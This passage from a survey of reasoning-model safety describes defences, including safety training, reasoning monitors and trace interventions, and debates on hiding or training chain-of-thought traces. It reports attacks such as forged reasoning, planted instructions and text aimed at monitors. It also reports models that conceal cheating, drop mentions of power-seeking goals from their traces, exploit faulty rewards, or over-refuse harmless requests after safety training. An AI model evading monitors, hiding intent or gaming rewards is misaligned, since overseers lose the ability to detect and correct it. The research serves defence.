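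Shortening the history also reduces the cost, provided the agent keeps the information it needs. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with a compressed history completed 10 with one provider's model and 11 with another's. Agents without any of the earlier results completed only two.

Caching does little against puzzles sent directly to a model. A provider can store its computations for a prompt and reuse them when the prompt is repeated, but Liu and colleagues' shortest puzzles averaged 60 tokens and produced replies of about 17,000 tokens, so nearly all the computation goes into the reply. Storing complete answers would save more, but an attacker can avoid this by varying the puzzle. Stored answers should help more against a decoy on a popular web page, where many users ask the same question and the model would have to solve the decoy only once.

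## Defences against manipulated reasoning

Some defences rely on the model to detect errors in its own reasoning, while others rely on a second model or on limits outside any model. The difference matters because an attack that corrupts a model's judgement may also disable any defence that depends on that judgement.

### Teaching a model its rules

Older safety training shows a model examples of good and bad answers, from which it has to infer the rules. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), models trained this way are still vulnerable to jailbreaks and still refuse harmless requests because they have to answer immediately and never see the rules. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for o1 and the rest of its o-series, teaches a model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them in its trace.

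OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It adds the relevant safety rules $s$ to the prompt and collects the model's traces $T$ and answers $A$ for a set of requests $x$. A reward model that has access to the rules filters the results. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains. The examples therefore come from

$$p(T, A \mid s, x),$$

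but the training raises $p(T, A \mid x)$, so the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same reward model scoring the replies. No human has to write or label any of the examples.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024 both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. Attackers have since defeated guardrails based on reasoning, for example by using forged reasoning against o4-mini, a later o-series model.

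A model that has learned to reason about rules may apply them only some of the time, even without an attack. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on the safety reasoning of seven larger ones, then sampled eight replies to each harmful request. Many requests that produced a harmful reply also produced safe replies more than half the time. When a reply was harmful, the model's internal activations were closer to those of the original model before safety training.

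Pathmanathan and Huang used this similarity to choose the safest of the eight replies. Attack success fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. Scores also fell by 7.6% on mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, though Pathmanathan and Huang describe the loss of usefulness as minimal. Writing eight replies also takes roughly eight times as much computation as writing one.

### Datasets of safe reasoning

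OpenAI didn't release its training data, so academic groups built their own. SafeChain (2025) has 40,000 examples with safety reasoning. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 in *STAR-1*. They collected about 41,000 harmful requests, sorted them into eight categories, and wrote a policy for each category. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about each request, given the relevant policy. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, relevance to the policy and sound reasoning, and the team kept only examples with full marks on all three. They then cut these down to the final 1,000, keeping a balance of topics and sources.

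They fine-tuned five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on this data. Safety is the average share of safe responses on four benchmarks, and reasoning is the average accuracy on five.

| Model size (parameters) | Safety, before → after | Reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8% → 90.3% | 44.2% → 43.0% |
| 7 billion | 45.4% → 93.3% | 60.4% → 57.4% |
| 8 billion | 55.7% → 94.6% | 56.3% → 55.2% |
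| 14 billion | 64.5% → 95.6% | 70.2% → 68.8% |
| 32 billion | 68.4% → 96.1% | 74.8% → 76.1% |

The full SafeChain dataset, 40 times as large, brought the two smallest models to only about 71%. Wang, Tu and colleagues credit the explicit policies and the strict filter.

The reasoning in the examples mattered too. Training on the refusals alone, with the traces deleted, brought safety to 54.1% in the smallest model, 79.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 89.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model. This resembles the failure of answer-only unlearning, where the model still writes its old trace, which leads it towards the old answer. Ordinary models that don't write traces did slightly better with the refusals alone.

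*FuSaR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two safety-training datasets, SafeChain and STAR-1, against a simple attack that makes harmful requests more concrete, which draws a model into longer reasoning. Under this attack, 77% of the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning traces were harmful before safety training, 65% after training on SafeChain and 12.5% after training on STAR-1. With the original wording, 1% were harmful after training on STAR-1, so even a small change to the requests brought back some of the harmful reasoning.

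Chen and colleagues' method, FuSaR, keeps more of the model's original reasoning in the training examples. It replaces dangerous entities, quantities and procedures with general terms, then adds a refusal. They report that this improves safety without harming reasoning ability. But the trace still outlines a harmful method, so it may protect less against leakage than a trace that only discusses why to refuse.

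Written principles can also guide a model without retraining. Li, Hou and colleagues rated traces against twenty safety principles and found that the risk was concentrated in a few of them. Steering models by several principles at once while they ran reduced harmful traces and answers, including on prompts from unfamiliar sources. The model with the best balance kept most of its general ability.

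### The safety tax

The loss of ability that comes with safety training is called the safety tax. If $J(\theta)$ is a model's reasoning performance with weights $\theta$, and $\theta_0$ are its weights before the safety training, *SAVeR²* defines the tax as

$$\mathcal{T} = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr).$$

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affects reasoning accuracy in s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen 2.5. They trained one copy on 1,000 examples from SafeChain and another on 1,000 examples from their own dataset, DirectRefusal, in which a short, fixed reasoning trace is followed by a refusal. They measured reasoning accuracy as the average score on two mathematics tests and one science test.

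| Model | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| Reasoning model, before safety training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it reduced the model's accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it, probably because the model learned to cut its reasoning short in general. SafeChain reduced accuracy by seven points and left nearly a third of the answers harmful.

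The loss in accuracy varied widely between models. After training on SafeChain, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model lost only one point on the science test, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost so little because SafeChain's traces came from a related DeepSeek model. Another model, LIMO, lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

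STAR-1's average loss was only 1.1 points. Better data may explain this, but Huang and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high as STAR-1's, and a higher rate changes a model more with each step. Wang, Yu and colleagues define the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance, but "inevitable" is too strong because the largest STAR-1 model improved slightly.

Several methods try to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews some of them, including one that freezes the parameters most critical for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* trains on safety and reasoning tasks together and compares the two updates at each step. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients for safety and reasoning. If $\langle g_s, g_r \rangle$ is negative, the safety update would damage reasoning, and the method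 removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r \rangle}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

The corrected update no longer degrades reasoning, at least for small steps. In a 7-billion-parameter model, average safety rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while general ability fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. The correction accounts for a modest part of these results, since the model scored 2.5 points lower on mathematics and 1.2 points lower on programming without it.

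Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which these figures don't measure. On three tests of such requests, the original model refused 4.7% on average. After *SAVeR²* training, it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% when the training included harmless examples. Wang, Tu and colleagues had the same problem with STAR-1. When they added harmless requests of this kind to the training data, the share of such requests that their models answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, but safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

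Models also need to keep reasoning safely throughout the trace. *RAPO* (2026) argues that a brief safety judgement fails when the request is complex and the rest of the trace is long, which fits the evidence on refusal dilution. *AdvChain* (2025) describes a snowball effect in models trained on safe reasoning, where excessive caution also escalates as the trace continues. Mao and colleagues therefore train models by correcting the particular steps where they override their own recognition of a risk. This improved safety with comparable reasoning performance, but they didn't test it on substantially larger models.

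### Watching the reasoning as it appears

A monitor can check the trace from outside, provided that a corrupted step looks different from a sound one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built the Reasoning Safety Monitor on three properties of safe reasoning:

- Task fidelity means that the trace addresses the question asked, with all its conditions.
- Inferential validity means that every step follows from the question and the earlier steps.
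- Process integrity means that the reasoning makes progress towards an answer, without loops, digressions or missing steps.

The monitor is an ordinary language model with a detailed prompt. It runs alongside the reasoning model and receives the trace in steps, each ending at a blank line or after 512 tokens. With each new step, it also receives the question and all the earlier steps. It then reports whether the new step is unsafe, which of six kinds of error it contains, where the error is, and a level of confidence. An unsafe verdict stops the reasoning model. The monitor is prompted to ignore questions and guesses such as "Maybe X is true", since sound reasoning contains many of them.

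The monitor found the first unsafe step in 92% of 600 faulty traces with Gemini 3 Flash and in 90% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. The best existing checker, a model trained to grade mathematical steps, found it in 74%. Logical fallacies were the hardest to locate, at 77%.

They then ran it during live attacks. BadChain, described earlier, plants a false step through worked examples, and another attack plants a wrong answer in the prompt. OverThink slows a model down with decoy problems, and Deadlock traps it in repetition with altered token embeddings. The table shows success rates for the first two attacks, which target correctness, and the average number of tokens written under the two slowdown attacks.

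| Attack | Reasoning model | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 0.5% |
| BadChain | Qwen3-30B | 82% | 0% |
| Planted answer | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15% | 0% |
| Planted answer | Qwen3-30B | 18% | 0% |
| OverThink | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 939 tokens | 273 tokens |
| Deadlock | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8,192 tokens | 52 tokens |

These effects are large, but if a defence stops the model and the system doesn't try again, the user gets no answer, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service still succeeds.

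The monitor stopped 2.07% of correct traces in one collection and 5.75% in another. At the lower rate, if only one request in 1,000 is an attack and the other traces are all sound, the monitor raises about 21 false alarms for every attack it catches ($999 \times 0.0207 \approx 20.7$). Ordinary mistakes would trigger more alarms, though those might be welcome. On standard tests, the monitor left GPT-4o's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 2.7 points on general knowledge.

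On harmless mathematics problems, replies took 14% less time with the monitor than without it. A monitor can't speed up a trace that it leaves alone, so the difference presumably comes from the traces it stopped. Under BadChain, replies took 4% more time with the monitor.

The attacks in these tests are fairly easy to recognise, such as a multiplication by 2.1 that the question doesn't call for. Other manipulations leave each step valid. For example, the booking assistant can reason correctly from a false claim on a restaurant's page and still take the wrong action. Harmful content can also follow from sound reasoning, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues leave it to content filters. *TRACE* found that existing content filters are often less accurate on traces than on answers.

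The design also assumes that the attacker has no direct access to the monitor. But the monitor reads the question and the trace, and both may contain the attacker's text. A planted passage could therefore contain instructions for the monitor as well as the model. The monitor also needs the raw trace, so the provider could use the monitor, but a customer who receives only a summary can't.

### Reminders inside the trace

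An operator can also insert text into the trace to keep the model on course. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) calls this thinking intervention. The system detects a chosen string, such as the marker that opens the reasoning, and adds a sentence in the model's own voice. This defence is a form of pre-filled reasoning and relies on the model's tendency to continue from inserted text, which attackers also exploit.

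The main injection test gave each model a task along with data that contained an unrelated instruction. The inserted reminder told the model to follow only the instructions in the task. The table shows how often four models from early 2025 ignored the unrelated instruction, depending on where the reminder was placed.

| Model | No reminder | In the prompt | In the trace | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
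| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

Performance on the main task stayed within about one point. The table only partly supports the paper's claim that inserting a reminder in the trace is clearly better than putting one in the prompt. Insertion did no better for the 14-billion-parameter model and worse for QwQ-32B. Using both was best for every model, but the models still obeyed between a third and three fifths of the planted instructions. The smallest model's high score may reflect its lower ability to carry out the planted task at all.

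The effect on harmful requests was larger. Without a reminder, R1 models refused fewer than 20% of them. Starting the trace with the sentence "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised the refusal rate by more than 40 percentage points, while the number of harmless requests that the two larger models answered fell by less than 2%. With both this sentence and a prompt that put safety first, R1-Qwen-32B refused about 75% of harmful requests.

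Reminders worked best at the start of the trace, perhaps because a long line of reasoning is hard to redirect. Longer reminders made the model safer but also led it to refuse more harmless requests.

This defence adds little overhead and needs no training, but customers of closed models generally can't use it, because providers don't let them write into the trace. Providers have good reason to prevent this, since an interface that accepts a reminder also accepts an attacker's text, as the pre-filling experiments showed. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It likewise warns about interfaces that let users write the start of a reply, and lists prompt injection, role-play and automated searches for adversarial prompts as the main ways to make current models misbehave.

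### Instructions ranked by their source

The inserted reminder specifies which instructions a model should follow. Instruction-priority training aims to make the model follow them by default. Developers give the model examples in which sources conflict, such as a user asking for a summary of a document that contains a different instruction, and train it to follow the source with more authority. SecAlign, for instance, trains the model on pairs of replies to an input with a planted instruction, so that it learns to prefer the reply that ignores the planted instruction.

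Such training works only if the model can tell where text came from, and role confusion shows that it often can't. Removing typed thinking tags from incoming text helps some models and not others. Edelman and colleagues' experiments suggest that developers would need to train and test against imitations of both the content and the structure of a trusted role, because training against one kind of imitation can make the other more effective.

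Ranking instructions also does little against text that contains no instructions, which is why the false criteria in the *Reasoning Hijacking* tests still reversed some correct decisions after SecAlign training. The model must also rely less on outside text for facts, but it can't ignore such text entirely, because its task often requires reading web pages and e-mails.

Reasoning seems to help models handle explicit conflicts between instructions. But in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, GPT-5.4 still got about four in ten cases wrong at high reasoning effort, which is too many for an agent with access to a bank account.

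### Limits on what an agent can do

An operator can restrict an agent's actions regardless of the reasoning in its trace. Suppose the booking assistant's software lets it send a restaurant only a name, a time and the number of guests. A forged note might convince the assistant to add the age to the form, but the software would reject it. In Ye and colleagues' web-page test, a list of approved upload destinations would have kept the file of secrets from the attacker even when the forged reasoning worked. Illendula and colleagues' agents only had to summarise a document, so they didn't need permission to change a shared repository.

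Restricting a model's permissions doesn't prevent attacks that need only the permissions its job requires. An agent that maintains a repository must be able to edit it, and the same permission allows both repairs and sabotage. A spam filter must be able to mark messages as legitimate, so permissions can't stop it from letting spam through. In a chat, the answer itself may be harmful.

The operator can require a person to approve such actions. This works best if the person sees the proposed action itself, because an agent's account of its work may omit the manipulation, as it often did in Illendula and colleagues' tests.

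### Tested and untested combinations

The next table shows which attacks researchers have used against each defence in the experiments described here, and some important ones that are missing.

| Defence | Attacks tested | Missing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment (o-series) | Jailbreaks, long puzzles, forged reasoning | Poisoned training data |
| SafeChain, STAR-1, *SAVeR²* | Harmful requests, jailbreaks | Forged reasoning, false criteria |
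| Reasoning Safety Monitor | Corrupted examples, planted answers, slowdowns | Forged reasoning, false criteria, text aimed at the monitor |
| Thinking intervention | Harmful requests, unrelated planted instructions | Forged reasoning, false criteria |
| StruQ and SecAlign | Prompt injections, false criteria | Forged reasoning in the model's own style |
| Limits on agents | Costly tool loops | Hijacked actions within the agent's permissions |

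Most rows of the table don't include forged reasoning, although an attacker can deliver it with only a message or a web page, and it has worked on commercial models. Testing the monitor against it would be informative, because a forged note that grants permission may contain no logical error, and the steps after it can follow correctly. The monitor would have to detect that the permission came from the wrong source, which its three properties don't directly cover.

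Researchers have studied defences for poisoned models a little more. Notably, Chang and colleagues used safety training to repair a model with a backdoor. Nobody has shown that this kind of training would remove a planted product recommendation, which breaks no safety rule.

Researchers have mostly tested the defences one at a time. An exception is thinking intervention, which made even safety-trained models safer.

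## Whether traces should be shown, hidden or trained

A provider can show reasoning traces to users, hide them, or train the model to write traces that would be harmless if read. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide raw traces and offer summaries. A provider that hides traces can also train the model to make them harmless.

### The case for hiding

The argument for hiding traces has three premises: they contain material that could be used to cause harm, hiding them keeps that material from people who would misuse it, and this protection outweighs what users lose.

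The first premise is well supported. Traces have contained personal data that the final answers left out and criminal methods that the model then refused to give, and competitors can learn more from traces than from answers alone. Hiding traces also lets a model think about a dangerous subject while deciding what to withhold, which Panfilov and colleagues consider beneficial.

The second premise is weaker. Outsiders could read hidden traces from all three companies until the summer of 2026, when the providers closed the flaw in their encrypted reasoning blocks. A provider can still see the traces it hides from customers, and a competitor can get some of the benefit of a real trace from an imitation.

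The best objection is to the third premise. Users can't see what a hidden trace records about them, so they can't correct it, remove a single detail from it, or tell how the model used their data to reach a decision. Panfilov and colleagues want providers at least to disclose when personal information enters a hidden trace and to specify how encryption protects it. This would help users decide what to share, but it would help the employee in the earlier expense-report example, whose agent concluded that they were looking for a new job, only if they could also read that conclusion.

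The objection is strongest when the data belongs to the reader, as in the restaurant booking. But in the hospital-portal tests, showing the trace to the logged-in user would have disclosed other patients' records. A provider that serves both kinds of application can't satisfy everyone with a single rule for showing traces.

### Summaries as a compromise

A summary of a reasoning trace is supposed to tell the user roughly how the model reasoned without revealing the full text. It can still leak sensitive information, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries contained passwords, and it can also fail to convey how the model reasoned.

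In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues published a comparison between Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning trace on a geometry problem from AIME 2025 and the summary of that trace. The summary described an orderly solution that applied the law of cosines, found two right-angled triangles and set up coordinates. In the decoded trace, the model first called the question a known competition problem and gave the correct answer, 60. It started to calculate only after that, interrupting itself to try to remember the solution and attributing the problem to the wrong year.

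The researchers say they found a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, but they give examples rather than a rate. The decoded text was also a copy made by another model, so its exact wording is uncertain.

How much this mismatch matters depends on why someone reads the summary. A student who wants to follow the geometry may still find the summary useful, but a tester who wants to know whether the model solved the problem or remembered it would draw the wrong conclusion. A fluent summary can also hide that the trace is barely readable. One decoded GPT-5 trace in the same study was mostly clipped fragments, and the researchers found such text more often in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini.

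### Discarding traces after each turn

Panfilov and colleagues also ask whether traces need to be kept after the turn in which the model writes them. The trace could be deleted once the model has answered, leaving no copy on the server or in the customer's software. Several providers support this, and modern Qwen models have a setting for it.

Short-lived traces would leave no reasoning in session logs for a stranger to decode. They would also prevent a planted block from influencing a later session, and stop the model from repeating a record that appeared only in an old trace, as Olmo 3 7B Think sometimes did. They would not prevent a leak that someone reads as it appears, or an attack that succeeds within the turn.

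If a model's reasoning trace is deleted, the model has to work things out again or put whatever it will need into the visible answer, where private data may be more exposed than before. Deletion also destroys evidence. An automated monitor can read the trace before it is deleted, but an investigator who learns of an incident a week later will have only the monitor's verdict and the agent's actions. The loss is serious when an agent has spent two days editing a company's code, but hardly matters when a model has answered a single question about a restaurant.

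### The case for showing

People who favour showing traces argue that faults are found sooner when more people can look for them, and that users have reasons to look that a provider may lack. A user may recognise their own data, or notice that the model has adopted a claim from a web page. Panfilov and colleagues think that, leaving distillation aside, giving users the unredacted reasoning is safer than leaving oversight to a small group of researchers. They suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the traces of older models.

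The research on leaks gives this some support. Much of it depends on open-weight models, because outsiders can read their traces. But those readers were researchers, who usually searched thousands of replies with automated tools. Ordinary users may seldom open a long trace, so they could contribute much less.

Visible traces can help attackers too. A trace may show which rule the model considered and why it refused, so an attacker can see what to change in the next attempt. Attackers can also learn the model's style from its traces, and Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning worked far better when it imitated that style. Hiding traces is a limited defence, though, because the same attack usually worked on o4-mini, whose raw traces OpenAI does not show.

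Showing traces to customers might also give developers a strong incentive to train the model to write nicer ones, because an offensive or alarming passage becomes a legal and reputational problem once customers can read it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give this as a reason showing traces could backfire, but they do not recommend for or against showing them.

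### Why researchers want to leave the trace alone

Training the trace might resolve the dispute, since a clean trace would be safe to show and would do less damage if it leaked. *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* argues for it because harmful content persists behind safe answers and malicious users may get hold of it. This position assumes that training can remove the harmful text and that the remaining trace is still an accurate record of what the model is doing. The experiments with STAR-1 and with privacy training support the first assumption, at least for smaller models, but the second is disputed.

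How traces are handled matters because developers use them to look for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Monitorability is the degree to which a reader can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its trace. It differs from faithfulness, because a monitor may overlook a problem in a trace that accurately reflects the model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes this point using 200 code-analysis tasks.

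Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, give two reasons why traces can be monitored. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information about each token passes through a fixed number of layers and can return from a late layer to an early one only as written text. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace. The second is propensity. Models often write down their plans even when they don't need to, including plans to cheat on a task or obey a planted instruction.

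Neither reason guarantees that the incriminating part appears. A model may do that part internally, and some harmful actions take little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues accordingly recommend monitoring as an additional layer of safety and call the opportunity fragile. They list several ways to lose it:

- Much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could make traces drift away from readable language.
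- Rewarding the trace directly, for example for being short or inoffensive, could make it a less accurate record.
- Training the answer to look good can change the trace as well, because the same weights produce both.
- New architectures might reason internally and have no need to write anything down.

Training that rewards only the final answer does little to control what a model writes in its reasoning trace. This makes the trace useful as evidence of the model's reasoning, but it also means the trace can leak information. Training the model to leave out the unwanted text may stop the leaks but make the trace less reliable as evidence.

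This objection is weaker for privacy training, because replacing a card number with a placeholder removes no evidence of intent. Penalising a model for writing that it plans to cheat, however, may teach it to cheat without writing so. Privacy training can still cause trouble indirectly by giving the model more control over its trace, which is how Puerto and colleagues' method works. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats poor control as reassuring. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its trace in only 0.3% of cases when the trace was 10,000 characters long.

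Korbak and colleagues think a developer could reasonably train the trace if doing so greatly improved a model's behaviour and only slightly reduced its monitorability. That reduction is hard to measure, as OpenAI found when it graded traces by mistake.

### The accidentally graded traces

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some language models that graded its reinforcement learning could read the traces of the models they were scoring, so passages in a trace could have raised or lowered the reward. The safety organisation Redwood Research examined the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, after OpenAI shared a draft. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed traces in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet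 4.6.

OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have done substantial damage, because access to the traces had no easily measurable effect on the scores that the graders gave, and the models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the monitorability score.

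Redwood Research mostly agrees. It says the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large, obvious effect, but both tests could have missed a small or narrow one. Graders with slightly different prompts might disagree in 3% of cases anyway, so a 1% effect from reading the trace would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

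A narrow effect is easiest to see in a hypothetical case from the review. Suppose that the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the graded traces, and that the grader marked down only those. The share of all training attempts affected would be

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015.$$

The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its traces, and the monitorability score would stay the same. Redwood Research roughly guesses that the whole training run used ten trillion tokens, which would make this share 150 million. (The review gives a figure ten times as large, which must be a mistake.) Redwood Research argues that even a tiny fraction of such a run may exceed the training in most published experiments on the subject. The corrected figure weakens that comparison but doesn't refute it.

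OpenAI had also run experiments to test how much grading of a trace makes it unreliable. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI examined, including how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. A rare admission of a harmful goal might respond to training quite differently. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they considered this unlikely, but could not share why.

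Redwood Research puts the chance that the grading suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%. Even then, it expects that the trace would usually reveal an attempt to do something damaging, though earlier evidence that the model had the goal would be missing. Outsiders can't check the training records, but they can check part of this because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test datasets and the code for the score.

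### Pressure from the answer alone

Keeping graders from seeing the trace may not be enough to keep it monitorable. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models with misspecified rewards based only on the output. One reward favoured answers that exceeded the prompt's word limit, another favoured responses by Gemini over equally good ones by Claude, and a third favoured programs that passed some tests and failed others. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models with correct rewards.

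The models with faulty rewards did the wrong thing in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the copies. A monitor that read the prompt and the trace flagged only 18% of these failures. In the word-limit task, a model could write three times the permitted length after a trace mainly about staying within the limit.

The reward faults were deliberately extreme, and the monitor had no access to the output. A word count would have caught the long answers. But real reward faults are often ones that nobody has thought to check for, and the trace gave little warning in such cases.

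Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what its training rewards. They collect attempts with high and low rewards, have a language model infer a description of the reward, and add that description to the prompts during training. The model then tends to mention the rewarded behaviour in its trace. This raised monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method doesn't require knowing the fault in the reward in advance.

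### Training for information instead of cleanliness

A developer can also reward traces for being informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, maximise the mutual information between the trace $T$ and the answer $A$, given the prompt $x$. This is the amount that reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer. For each prompt the model writes $n$ traces with answers, and each pair earns

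$$r_i = \frac{1}{|A_i|}\left[\log p(A_i \mid x, T_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(A_i \mid x, T_k)\right],$$

where $|A_i|$ is the length of the answer. The reward is high when an answer is much more likely after its own trace than after a typical trace for the same prompt. A trace that would fit any answer earns nothing.

A model could exploit this by inventing a private code. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise changes to $p(A \mid x, T)$, the answers that follow from a given trace, so that words keep roughly their old meaning. Because the training uses no monitor, the model gets no feedback on what a particular monitor misses.

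They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that earlier training had taught to cheat on programming tests and conceal it.

| Training | Cheating detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None (concealing model) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informative traces, no penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Informative traces, with penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Rewarding longer traces instead brought detection to only 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. The method undid part of the concealment, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of cases.

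It also helped gpt-oss-120b after training had shortened its reasoning. On a set of science questions, monitorability had fallen only slightly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. It recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME problems it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

Making traces informative and keeping them private are different goals. The reward increases with anything in the trace that makes the answer more predictable. If the booking assistant is going to give a restaurant the user's phone number, a trace that contains the number gets a higher reward. If it is going to withhold the user's age, writing the age in the trace adds little reward but is not penalized. A developer who wants both properties would have to train for privacy separately and then check that the trace is still useful for monitoring.

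A trace that determines the answer is also a better target for manipulation. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared how much models' answers depended on their written reasoning with how sycophantic the models were, meaning how readily they agreed with the user. Models whose answers depended more on the reasoning, mostly those trained to reason with reinforcement learning, were also more sycophantic. This is a correlation, and each model's score rests on only two to six tasks. If it holds more widely, developers who make traces more useful to monitors will also need stronger protection against text meant to steer the reasoning.
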